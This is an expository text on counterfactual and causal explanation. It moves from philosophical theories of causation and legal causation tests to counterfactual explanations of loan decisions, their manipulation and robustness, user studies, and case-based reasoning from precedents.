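The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates this with an example from Adam Elga. Gretta cracks an egg at eight o'clock, fries it and eats it. If she had not cracked it, she would not have eaten it. One small miracle just before eight is enough to stop her, and the rest follows from the laws. In a rival world she never cracks the egg, but everything from shortly after eight onwards is as it actually was. Lewis thought this world would need many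 miracles to account for the egg in the pan, the shell in the bin and Gretta's memory of cracking it. Elga replied that it needs only one. Moving a few molecules in the pan and running the laws backwards from there gives a bizarre past in which a rotten egg slowly becomes fresh, without any further miracle. Nearly all philosophers hold the past fixed, but they still disagree about what justifies doing so.

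Holding the past fixed also helps to separate causes from mere signs. A barometer falls before a storm but doesn't cause it. Lewis thought that in the closest world with a higher reading, the air pressure is the same and the barometer is wrong, so the storm still comes. He rejected backtracking, the reasoning that a higher reading would have meant higher pressure and therefore no storm.

Under Lewis's definition of causation, one event *depends causally* on another if it would not have occurred without the other, and one event *causes* another if a chain of such dependence leads from the first to the second. The chain handles cases with a backup cause. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and her partner holds his fire when he sees her pull the trigger. The death does not depend on her aim, because her partner would have fired if she had not. But her bullet would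 not have been in the air if she had not aimed. And if that bullet had vanished in mid-flight, the dictator would have survived, because her partner had already given up. A chain of dependence therefore connects her aim with the death, but none connects her partner's aim with it.

This solution fails when the backup is interrupted later. In an example by Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had stood. Even if Suzy's rock had vanished in mid-flight, Billy's would have broken the bottle, so no chain of dependence connects Suzy's throw to the shattering. Lewis eventually proposed that a cause influences whether, when and how its effect occurs. If Suzy had thrown slightly earlier, the shattering would have been different, while the same change to Billy's throw would have made no difference.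 But this proposal counts too many things as causes. Rain in December may delay a forest fire from January to February, but few people would say that the rain caused the fire.

Lewis set aside the case in which both rocks hit at once and either would have been enough. In a footnote, he called such examples "useless as test cases" because he had no firm opinion about them.

### Explanation as an imagined experiment

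Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward kept the counterfactuals but replaced the comparison of possible worlds with an idealised experiment. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (2003), they argue that an explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" by showing how the outcome would change if someone intervened on the factors cited to explain it. An intervention on a factor must affect the outcome only through that factor. For example, if someone waters a plant with a high-pressure hose and the pressure damages it, they have not intervened on the water alone.

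In their example, a plant's height depends on water and fertiliser:

height = a × water + b × fertiliser + U

The letters a and b stand for fixed numbers, and U covers unknown influences. This formula is not a law of nature, and other plants may not follow it, but it still explains the plant's height if it predicts, at least roughly, how the height would change with different amounts of water or fertiliser. It must hold for all values near the actual ones, because a formula that gives the right answer only at scattered points is right by coincidence. A theory of plant physiology would explain more deeply, since it would still hold where the simple formula fails.

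Interventions can also settle questions that statistics leave open. Woodward illustrates this in *Explanation* with the barometer example. The reading, the air pressure and the storm would show the same pattern of correlations whether the pressure caused both the reading and the storm, or the reading caused the pressure and the pressure caused the storm. Moving the needle by hand would distinguish the two cases, because it would affect the weather only in the second.

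### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels. Chari and colleagues use his scheme to argue that explainable AI needs causal methods.

| Level | Question | Example | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | What does seeing X tell me about Y? | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | P(y given x) |
| Intervention | What happens to Y if I do X? | Will aspirin cure my headache? | P(y given do(x)) |
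| Counterfactual | What would Y have been if X had been different? | Was it the aspirin that cured my headache? | P(y under x, given that x′ and y′ occurred) |

The first two levels give different results when something affects both X and Y. If men take a drug more often than women and also recover more often without it, people who take the drug will recover more often than people who don't, even if it does nothing. Unlike the second level, the third uses information about what happened in the particular case.

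A structural causal model, the system of variables and equations that Miller used to define contrastive explanation, can answer questions at all three levels. Suppose a plant's height in centimetres is 20 + 3 × water + U, with water in litres. One plant received 4 litres and grew to 37 centimetres. To find how tall it would have grown with 6 litres takes three steps:

1. **Abduction:** use what happened to work out the unknown influences. The formula gives 37 = 20 + 12 + U, so U is 5.
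2. **Action:** set the water to 6 litres, ignoring whatever normally determines how much water the plant gets, and leave everything else alone.
3. **Prediction:** compute the result, which is 20 + 18 + 5 = 43 centimetres.

If U averages zero, a new plant given 6 litres would reach 38 centimetres on average, which answers the intervention question. The counterfactual answer for this plant is 5 centimetres higher because it has already grown better than average. Pearl calls the change in the second step "surgery" because it cuts a variable off from its usual causes. It serves much the same purpose as Lewis's small miracle.

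The lender's formula has no hidden influences, so the abduction step is trivial there.

Structural models can also handle Suzy and Billy by holding fixed what happened outside the route from the supposed cause to the effect. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so to test whether Suzy's throw was a cause, we ask what would have happened if she had not thrown and his rock had still not hit.

| Supposed situation | Suzy's rock | Billy's rock | Bottle |
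|---|---|---|---|
| Both throw, as they did | Hits | Misses | Shatters |
| Suzy does not throw | – | Hits | Shatters |
| Suzy does not throw, and Billy's rock still misses | – | Misses | Survives |
| Billy does not throw, and Suzy's rock still hits | Hits | – | Shatters |

The third row makes Suzy's throw a cause, and the last row shows that Billy's was not.

If both rocks hit at once, holding Billy's throw fixed no longer helps. Hitchcock's solution is to suppose that Billy had not thrown and check whether the shattering then depends on Suzy's throw. It does, so her throw counts as a cause, and so does his by the same reasoning. But this test also counts some useless acts as causes. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, but the would-be killer has changed his mind and never added any poison. If he had added it, the man's survival would have depended on the antidote,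 so the bodyguard counts as a cause of it. Peter Menzies proposed supposing only what is normal. Since people don't normally throw rocks at bottles or poison coffee, this counts both throws as causes but not the antidote. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer object that no single notion of normality gives clear verdicts, and they attribute its influence on our judgements to bias.

### But for the defendant's act

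Courts have to decide cases of this kind even when intuitions about them are unclear. To hold someone liable for a harm, they usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" what the defendant did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that this is the main test for "cause in fact" in English-speaking countries. A further requirement, proximate cause, rules out causes that are too remote.

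The but-for test requires proof of what would have happened without the defendant's act, which is often hard to establish. If a defendant destroyed a tugboat's life preserver and a sailor then fell overboard and drowned, the court has to decide whether anyone would have thrown it in time and far enough. It must also choose what to imagine in place of the defendant's act, such as a life preserver ready for use or one that the heavy seas had already destroyed. This choice raises Lewis's problem of similarity again, and someone's liability may depend on it.

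The but-for test has a different problem when two events would each have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose two people independently start fires that join and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. Under the test, neither fire was a cause, because the house would have burned without it. Judges find this conclusion absurd and hold both people liable. If one fire destroys the house before the other arrives, they hold only the person who started that fire liable.

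The best-known repair is the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were together enough for the effect, and the set would not have been enough without it. The first fire, dry timber and oxygen were together enough to burn the house. Without the fire, the timber and oxygen were not enough, so the fire was a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second fire. A fire that arrives after the house has burned down fails the test because its set of conditions does not include a standing house. To apply the test, a court needs to know which conditions are enough for which effects. That knowledge depends on general causal laws, so the test is no longer purely counterfactual.

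The same puzzle arises with machine learning models. A spam filter might flag a message that contains both "prize" and "winner" when either word would be enough. Comprehensiveness tests a word by removing it and checking whether the message is still flagged. This is in effect a but-for test, so neither word qualifies as a cause, whereas both do under the NESS test.

Courts have tried other fixes. In one, they ask whether the house would have burned at exactly the same time and in exactly the same way without the defendant's fire. This usually gives the right answer for two fires, but if the effect is described in enough detail, nearly everything becomes a cause of nearly everything else. In another, they ask whether the fire was a "substantial factor", a term so vague that judges can use it to support whatever they already think.

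### Why courts ignore the oxygen

The but-for test also counts too many conditions as causes. Without oxygen in the air over England, the English would not have defeated the Spanish Armada, but no historian would list the oxygen among the causes. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that courts choose among the necessary conditions in the same way as everyone else. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) describes their main concern as distinguishing conditions that count as causes for legal purposes from those that don't. They thought that free, informed and voluntary human acts qualify, as do abnormal events or coincidences, and that the remaining conditions are background.

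These acts and events can also break a causal chain. Suppose a man plants a bomb beside a prison wall, knowing that it will kill a guard, and lights the fuse. The fuse goes out, and a passing stranger relights it for fun. Under the usual legal rules, the man who planted the bomb did not cause the guard's death, even though the guard would have lived if he had not planted it. An abnormality that was already there does not break the chain. If someone hits a man with an unusually thin skull and the man dies, the attacker caused his death.

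Lewis had deliberately left such choices out of his theory. He wanted to know what makes something one of an event's causes, and he treated which cause people mention as a separate question. This separation is useful when explaining a model, because whether a feature made a difference to the output is a question about the model, while the decision to mention it depends partly on what the listener considers normal.

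### What people change when they imagine alternatives

Hart and Honoré were trying to describe common sense, and Summers concludes in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that their two principles, abnormality and choice, have a good empirical basis. Research on imagined alternatives has found similar preferences.

*The Simulation Heuristic* (1982), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes an experiment in which participants read about the death of a Mr Jones. He was driving home when a teenager on drugs drove into his car at a crossing. Some participants read that he had left work at his usual time but taken an unusual route to enjoy the view. Others read that he had taken his usual route but left early. All of them then completed the sentence "If only..." as his family might have. About half of those who read about the unusual route changed the route, compared with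 about one in eight of the others. About a quarter of those who read about the early departure changed the time, while hardly anyone else did. Participants tended to replace the exceptional event with the normal one. Nobody suggested that Jones could have reached the crossing two or three seconds earlier, although that would have saved him.

People also prefer to imagine changes to things that someone could have controlled. Vittorio Girotto, Paolo Legrenzi and Antonio Rizzo (1991) told participants about a man who gets home too late to save his wife from a heart attack. Several things delay him, including a fallen tree and a stop at a bar for a beer. Most participants imagined him not stopping at the bar, wherever the stop came in the story. Ruth Byrne suggests in *The Rational Imagination* (2005) that when people think about a choice, they already have in mind both doing the thing and not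 doing it, so they have an alternative ready.

Timing also affects which events people imagine changing, even when it is irrelevant to the outcome. Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram (1990) asked people to imagine two players who each toss a coin and win money only if the coins match. The first player gets heads and the second gets tails. The tosses contribute equally to the loss, but most participants found it easier to imagine the second toss coming out differently, and they expected the second player to feel guiltier. Tim Miller, whose survey of explanation research covers this work, says social norms also influence what people imagine changing.

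When people imagine how an outcome could have been avoided, they do not always change what they consider its cause. David Mandel and Darrin Lehman (1996) returned to the story of Mr Jones and found that "if only" thoughts often focused on his own behaviour, while people asked to name the cause of the accident mostly blamed the other driver. A system that imitated such "if only" thoughts might therefore show people how someone could have avoided an outcome when they wanted to know what caused it.

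### What an explainer of AI must supply

A counterfactual explanation of a model's output requires a causal model to determine what else would change if an input changed. The lender's formula is a complete causal model of the scoring, but not of the applicant's life. According to the formula alone, she would have needed three more years in her job to reach a score of 20. If each extra year also brought her a raise of 2 thousand, two years would have been enough, because each would add 3 points instead of 2. The three-year figure shows how the model responds when one input changes, while the two-year figure shows what would have happened to her.

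The explainer also needs a measure of similarity. The applicant would have reached 20 with three more years in the job, 7.5 thousand less debt, or 12 thousand more income. Three is the smallest of these numbers, but if the lender recorded time in months it would be 36, the largest. Lewis left similarity vague and accepted that causation would therefore be vague too. A program that searches for the smallest change needs an exact measure, so someone has to choose the units and decide how much each kind of change counts.

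Finally, a counterfactual explanation needs a rule for which changes are allowed, and that rule depends on what the explanation is for. Someone checking how the formula works can change any input, including the applicant's years in the job. An explanation meant to help her get a loan this month should instead change something she can act on, such as her debt, because she cannot change when she started the job.

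## What does a counterfactual explanation tell the person affected?

When a loan applicant narrowly misses approval, a counterfactual explanation describes a change to her figures that would have led to approval. She may not care how the lender's model works. Mittelstadt and colleagues expect people in her position to ask whether they are being treated fairly and what they could do differently next time.

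In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that organisations give counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, favourable or not. They hoped people would use them to understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one in future. An organisation can produce these explanations without revealing its model's inner workings, because it only has to run the model on changed inputs.

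A counterfactual explanation is easy to check by running the model on the changed input. If the result is an approval, the explanation is true of the model's behaviour, whereas the weighted sum that LIME fits only approximates that behaviour. It is harder to decide which change to report and to know whether the applicant can make it.

### Searching for a nearby input

Let x stand for the applicant's real figures, c for a changed version of them, f(c) for the model's output on c, and y′ for the output she wants. The method looks for the c that makes this sum as small as possible:

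λ × (f(c) − y′)² + d(x, c)

The squared term measures how far the output is from the target, and d(x, c) measures how far the changed figures are from the real ones. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. The program raises λ and repeats the search until the output is close enough to the target.

Suppose only the applicant's years in the job can change, the target score is 20, and a change of 4 years counts as a distance of 1. If λ is 0.01, changing nothing gives a sum of 0.36 (0.01 × 6²), while adding three years gives 0.75, so the program changes nothing. If λ is 1, changing nothing gives 36, and the sum is lowest with 2.97 more years, which gives a score of 19.94. A larger λ brings the score closer to 20.

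The search works much like training a neural network, except that it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input in small steps. It can stop at an answer that is better than any close to it but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

### Three ways to gain six points

The applicant needs 6 more points for approval. Earning 12 thousand more, owing 7.5 thousand less or spending three more years in the job would each be enough. To compare thousands with years, the program can divide each change by the feature's typical spread among applicants. Suppose the spreads are 15 thousand for income, 5 thousand for debt and 4 years for time in the job. At another lender, whose applicants differ less in how long they have held their jobs, the spread for time in the job is 2 years.

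| Change | Distance if the spread for years is 4 | Distance if the spread for years is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by 12 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Debt down by 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Years up by 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Even if both lenders used the same formula, the first would tell her that she needed three more years in the job, and the second that she needed 12 thousand more in income. Both statements are true of the model, and which one she hears depends on how the lender measures distance.

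Wachter and colleagues measure spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median of all applicants' distances from the median value. A few extreme applicants barely affect it. But the measure describes how much people differ from each other, which may have little to do with how hard it is for one person to change.

The distance measure also affects how many features change. Wachter and colleagues add up the absolute changes, which tends to concentrate the change in a few features. If the first lender squared the scaled changes before adding them, the nearest input would have about 5 thousand more income, 0.9 thousand less debt and 1.4 more years. Each change is small, but advice to change all three is harder to remember and follow.

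They showed how much this matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each student, they searched for the nearest input that would give an average prediction. These are the answers for two white students, one predicted to do better than average and one worse:

| Distance | Better student: grade average, exam score | Worse student: grade average, exam score |
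|---|---|---|
| (Real figures) | 3.7, 48.0 | 2.7, 18.3 |
| Squared changes | −1.6, 45.9 | 8.4, 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by spread | 3.5, 33.1 | 2.9, 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by spread | 3.7, 32.4 | 2.7, 34.9 |

Without scaling, the search mostly changed the grade average, because grades cover a much smaller range than exam scores. It produced averages that no student could have. When it used scaled absolute changes, it changed only the exam score.

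The same experiment shows that a true counterfactual can leave out a factor the model relies on. For two Black students, the nearest counterfactual changed their race to white and raised their exam score, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. The white students' explanations mentioned only the exam. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

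### Which changes to allow

The impossible grade averages show why later methods add requirements to the basic search. A *plausible* counterfactual resembles inputs that could occur, so many programs keep the search close to the training data. A *feasible* one includes only changes that the person can make. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a counterfactual can be plausible without being feasible. A bank's records may contain plenty of people like the applicant with a higher credit score, but she can change her score only indirectly, through the things that affect it. They distinguish such features from those she can't change at all, such as her race.

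Each requirement excludes some answers, so the nearest remaining one may be further away. If the applicant needs a loan this month, the first lender has to rule out waiting until she has more years in the job, and the best single change becomes 12 thousand more income. If she can't get a raise either, the only option left is to change her debt, which is nearly twice as far away. Giving her several alternatives lets her choose the one that suits her.

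In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) compare their own explanation tool with sixteen others. Eleven of the seventeen produce counterfactual inputs. Nine of those eleven accept constraints on the changes, but fewer than half can aim for a varied set of alternatives. They credit only their tool, which lets users write constraints as equations and inequalities, with explanations that cover several models or periods of time. People differ in what they can change, and *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) is about fitting the constraints to each person.

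### The new job that changes nothing

Suppose the applicant hears that an income of 52 thousand would have got her approved. She finds a new job at that salary and applies again. Her years in the job are now 0, so her score is 26 − 12 + 0 = 14, the same as before. She would have needed a salary of 64 thousand in the new job. The explanation was true of the model as long as everything except income stayed the same, but she had no way to change only her income.

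*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) shows that features do not correspond neatly to actions. For example, someone who changes jobs to earn more starts again at zero years in the job, while waiting for a raise increases both income and years.

Karimi and colleagues search for the set of actions that would change the decision with the least effort, rather than for the nearest input that would change it. In their example, a bank lends to anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. According to an ordinary counterfactual, he would get the loan if he saved another $5,000 or earned another $25,000. But if people in his position save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 raise would also add $3,000 to his savings,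 which is enough to qualify (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000). By their measure, this raise takes about half as much effort as saving the extra $5,000 directly.

The method needs a structural causal model of the applicant's circumstances. For each possible action, the program follows Pearl's three steps (abduction, action and prediction) to compute her new figures, then runs the lender's model on them. Karimi and colleagues tried this on German credit records for 50 people a model had classed as risky. On average, following ordinary counterfactual advice took 39% more effort than following the causal advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the ordinary advice was to wait six years, while the causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less.

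These savings depend on the assumed causal model, which the researchers completed by fitting straight lines to the credit records. If that model is wrong, the recommended action may fail. Wachter and colleagues left out causal models partly because accurate ones are so hard to build. They also had in mind a use that doesn't need one. For example, if the lender recorded a debt of 15 thousand when she owed only 7.5 thousand, the ordinary counterfactual shows her that she was rejected because of the error, since correcting a record doesn't affect her salary or job. She needs causal assumptions when she treats the explanation as advice. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) addresses the case where nobody is sure which features affect which.

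### What the lender doesn't know or doesn't mention

Even with a causal model of income and job tenure, the lender would not know what else matters to the applicant. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance. If he follows advice to stay in his current job, he might get the loan but end up worse off. They also worry about features an explanation leaves out. An applicant who is told only about her income and debt may change jobs while trying to improve them, without knowing that her years in the job also affect the decision.

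Other problems come from the model. A lender's model might favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more, so an applicant who stays too long loses the benefit. The outcome also isn't always a yes or no. Changes that would get an applicant a high-interest loan may not get her a low-interest one, and Barocas and colleagues note that the lender could choose to explain whichever loan is more profitable.

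The lender could give applicants more information, such as several counterfactuals or a tool for trying out changes. Barocas and colleagues see some value in this, but point out that enough answers would reveal the model, which many firms hoped to avoid. Very few answers are enough to reveal a linear formula. If the lender told our applicant the three single changes that would each get her approved, she could work out its entire approval boundary. The lender could instead collect more information about her life to tailor its advice, but that would intrude on her privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the explanation is supposed to give her more control.

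Letting the applicant choose among changes therefore seems better than guessing what suits her, at least where the lender can tolerate revealing its decision boundary. The lender could also help by listing the features that must not get worse, which would reveal much less.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image with tiny changes, often invisible to a person, that make a classifier confidently put it in the wrong class. Finding the smallest such change is the same mathematical problem as finding the nearest counterfactual, and Wachter and colleagues themselves called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, ask why a counterfactual seems to explain an output while an adversarial example makes it more baffling.

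Wachter and colleagues suggested two differences between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. Researchers who studied adversarial examples mostly used distance measures that allow tiny changes to many pixels at once, and the resulting images lay slightly outside the range of real ones, so they did not represent possible worlds. Browne and Swift reject both distinctions. Earlier experiments had found that changing a single pixel was usually enough to make a network misclassify an image, and even such a small, simple change explains nothing to a viewer. Adversarial images also still fool networks after being printed and photographed, so they can exist in the world.

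They answer that the features have to mean something. "If your income had been higher" is informative because the applicant knows what income is and why a lender might care about it. A pixel's brightness has no such meaning. They conclude that counterfactuals can explain a deep network that works on raw data only if researchers find meaningful features inside it.

This argument is persuasive about what makes a counterfactual useful, but an adversarial example can still be faithful to the model. It correctly shows that the output depended on that pixel, which a developer would want to know. The loan model avoids the problem because its features are already familiar. Image classifiers need something like the concepts that Canizales and colleagues erased, along with evidence that the network uses them. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead changes the model itself. It aims to train models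 whose counterfactuals are plausible and actionable, and also tests whether such models resist adversarial examples.

### Choosing the convenient truth

One decision can have many true counterfactual explanations, so whoever explains it can choose one that looks good. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary lender, Bob, who turns down Alice. He tells her that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob claims to prefer explanations that change fewer features, so he should have mentioned her gender, which is one change instead of two.

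Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as reporting an explanation that does not rank first under the provider's own criterion, and they ask whether an auditor could catch it. In their tests on Adult, a standard dataset, the provider secretly avoids any explanation that mentions sex, relationship or marital status. If the provider claims to report the nearest counterfactual and shares all its code, the auditor can rerun the code and find nearer ones that the provider withheld. If the provider claims to minimise the number of changed features, many explanations tie, so the auditor finds nothing wrong in the first 10 cases and has to check 100 to find 8 that break the provider's rule. The provider can also look at the explanations first and then announce whichever reasonable criterion favours the one it prefers.

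An auditor with less access also has to deal with chance. The program in these tests swaps randomly chosen features for values from other people's records and stops at the first combination that changes the outcome. Hinns and colleagues ran it with different random starting numbers, with and without the ban on sensitive features, and compared the average number of changes over 500 people. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted search needed fewer changes than the unrestricted one. An auditor who sees slightly worse explanations can't tell whether the provider was hiding something or just had an unlucky run. Hinns and colleagues recommend making providers commit to a standard, reproducible procedure, because auditors can do so little afterwards.

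A dishonest lender can also build the deception into the model. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) exploits the fact that a step-by-step search can stop before it reaches the nearest counterfactual. The paper uses the distance to the counterfactual to measure the difficulty of recourse, meaning the steps a person can take to get a different decision. The researchers trained models for which the usual search found equally difficult recourse, on average, for a favoured group and a disadvantaged one, so an auditor who compared the averages would have found nothing unfair. But a small, fixed change to the favoured group's starting figures, such as adding half a year to men's ages, led the search to much nearer counterfactuals. On datasets about credit and violent crime, this made the distance 2 to 20 times smaller for the favoured group, without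 making the models less accurate.

Slack and colleagues found that adding noise to the search's starting point, limiting the features it may change, or using a simpler model could make the search more robust. The attack relies on a search that can miss the nearest answer, so a method that proves no nearer answer exists should resist it. That proof would not stop Bob, though, because he can still choose how distance is measured.

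### When models disagree or change

The applicant's explanation depends on which model the lender uses. Developers can often use the same data to train several models that are about equally accurate but disagree about particular people. Following advice based on one model may therefore not get the applicant approved by another.

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measured how often this happens. In one test, he trained 24 linear models on German credit records and looked at applicants whom at least half of the models rejected. He allowed each applicant a total change of 2, measuring the change in each feature in units of its standard deviation.

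| What the applicant needs | How often it was possible |
|---|---|
| A change that satisfies one given model | 92.5% |
| For every model, some change that satisfies it | 64.4% |
| A single change that satisfies all 24 models | 57.2% |

His algorithm looks for the single change by repeatedly proposing one, then giving more weight to the models furthest from accepting it before proposing the next. It succeeded in 57.1% of cases, close to the highest rate possible. When he raised the allowance to 5, it succeeded in 99.7%. Disagreement between models therefore meant that recourse took more effort for these applicants, but did not make it impossible. A larger allowance does not always make recourse more equal. On a dataset used to predict reoffending, doubling the allowance widened the gap between women's and men's success rates from 7.0 to 16.5 percentage points, although estimates of such gaps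 were often imprecise.

Lenders also retrain their models when the economy or their customers' behaviour changes. Suppose our applicant pays off 7.5 thousand of debt within a few weeks, but by then the lender has raised its approval line from 20 to 22. Her new score of 20 is no longer enough. The lender could have built in a margin by telling her to pay off 10 thousand, but if the line had stayed at 20, she would have paid off more than she needed to.

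Jabbari's results suggest that a margin against known models may not protect her against a new one. He tested his advice on 50 further linear models that his algorithm had not seen. On the German data, with the larger allowance, the advice worked for all 50 in 99% of cases. On another credit dataset, advice that had worked for all 24 original models never worked for all 50 new ones, though this is a harsher test than retraining once. On that same dataset, a competing method that prepares for a whole region of possible models succeeded in 99% of cases. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) also aims at advice that lasts.

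As Barocas and colleagues report, Wachter and colleagues argued that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. If the applicant made the recommended changes, the lender would have to approve her, even if its model had since changed. This would protect her better than any algorithm, and nobody would need to predict future models. But the lender would lose money if its old model was wrong about who repays, so it would probably give more cautious advice.

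### Do counterfactuals help people predict a model?

*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review in which only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users. In the paper's own experiment, 127 people learned to predict whether a simulated app would classify someone as over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: units of alcohol, body weight, gender, time spent drinking, and whether the person's stomach was full.

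Each participant judged 40 cases with feedback on the right answer, then 40 new cases without it. During the first 40, one group also read counterfactual explanations, for instance that John, who drank 4 units, would have been within the limit if he had drunk one unit less. Another group read causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units." A control group read only the outcome. The ratings in the table are sums of eight answers on a five-point scale.

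| Group | Correct predictions (both halves) | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People predicted the app's output slightly better with counterfactuals than with no explanation (p = .003), but not significantly better than with causal explanations. They nevertheless found counterfactuals much more satisfying and trustworthy than causal explanations, so their ratings were a poor guide to how much they had learned. The comparison also favoured counterfactuals, because they included a value that would have changed the outcome and the causal explanations did not. A causal explanation that gave the threshold might have done just as well.

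Earlier research had found a wider gap between how well people felt they understood a system and how well they did when tested. Warren and colleagues describe a study of a simulated app for people with diabetes. Contrastive rules made participants feel they understood the system better, but these participants were no better at predicting it than people who had no explanation, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. By contrast, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes a study by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions without reliably raising their confidence.

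Warren and colleagues also found that people's predictions improved between the first and second halves of the experiment for gender and stomach fullness, which had only two possible values, but not for units, weight or time. This happened whichever explanation people had read. All three figures in the loan model can take many values, as units, weight and time can. An applicant who hears that she needed 7.5 thousand less debt learns one point on the approval boundary, but not how much debt she could keep if her income also rose.

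## Can a decision be explained by earlier cases?

A counterfactual explanation compares the applicant with someone who may not exist. The lender could instead point to a real person, such as the earlier customer it approved on an income of 52 thousand. This is a case-based explanation, which explains a decision by citing similar past decisions or examples from a model's training data. Supporters of such explanations argue that analogies come naturally to people, and that training examples are real evidence because they usually set the standard the model should meet (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, 2024).

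### How courts use earlier cases

A precedent is an earlier decided case that bears on a new one. Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States follow the principle of *stare decisis* (Latin for "let the decision stand"), which requires them to decide similar cases in similar ways. Some precedents carry more authority than others. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) uses a simplified picture of the English civil courts in which every lower court must follow the Supreme Court and no court has to follow a county court. A higher court can also overrule a lower court's precedent, which then loses its authority.

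Deciding which cases are similar is often hard. Bench-Capon, in *HYPO'S Legacy*, mentions a series of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water as similar to a car. Each was dangerous without looking dangerous, which was the similarity that mattered for the legal question.

HYPO was a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed in the 1980s to argue about American trade secrets law. It had 33 cases and described them with 13 "dimensions", most of which ran from facts that favoured the plaintiff, whose secret was at stake, to facts that favoured the defendant. One dimension was the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff had disclosed the secret. HYPO argued in three steps, which Bench-Capon illustrates with a dispute between two companies, USM and Marson, over the manufacture of rivets:

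1. The plaintiff cites a similar case that an earlier plaintiff won, *Space Aero v Darling*.
2. The defendant *distinguishes* that case by pointing out a difference that matters: USM had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, and the plaintiff in *Space Aero* had not. The defendant also cites similar cases that earlier defendants won.
3. The plaintiff distinguishes those cases in turn, or finds a plaintiff who won despite the same weakness.

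A later program, CATO, replaced dimensions with simpler *factors*, which are either present or absent and always favour the same side. CATO also grouped factors under more general ones, which helped it generate arguments that a difference between two cases didn't matter. For example, one defendant may have bribed an employee and another may have deceived the plaintiff, but both got the secret dishonestly.

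### When a precedent settles a new case

HYPO and CATO could argue for either side, but they did not establish when a court has no choice. The philosopher John Horty proposed two models of this. In his *result model*, a precedent forces the same decision in any new case that is at least as strong for the winning side on every count. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*. If G is the precedent, F the new case and s the winning side, the condition is:

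G(d) ≤ₛ F(d) for every feature d

Here G(d) and F(d) are the two cases' values for the feature d, and ≤ₛ means "is no stronger for side s than". To apply the model to the loan example, the lender only needs to assume that more income, less debt and more years in the job all favour approval.

| Person | Income | Debt | Years | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier applicant A | 45 | 15 | 5 | Approved |
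| Earlier applicant B | 40 | 20 | 3 | Refused |
| New applicant | 50 | 12 | 5 | A forces approval |
| Our applicant | 40 | 15 | 3 | Nothing forced |

The new applicant earns more than A, owes less and has spent as long in her job, so the lender must approve her too. Our applicant earns less than A and has fewer years in her job, so A's approval doesn't settle her case. B's refusal doesn't settle it either, because she owes 5 thousand less than B. Under these two precedents, the lender could approve or refuse her.

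In the result model, a strength in one feature never makes up for a weakness in another. Someone with an income of 60, a debt of 16 and 5 years in the job would score 27.2 on the lender's formula, far above the approval line. But A's case does not force approval, because this person owes a thousand more than A did. The lender needs the formula's weights, or many more precedents, to know whether the extra income makes up for the extra debt.

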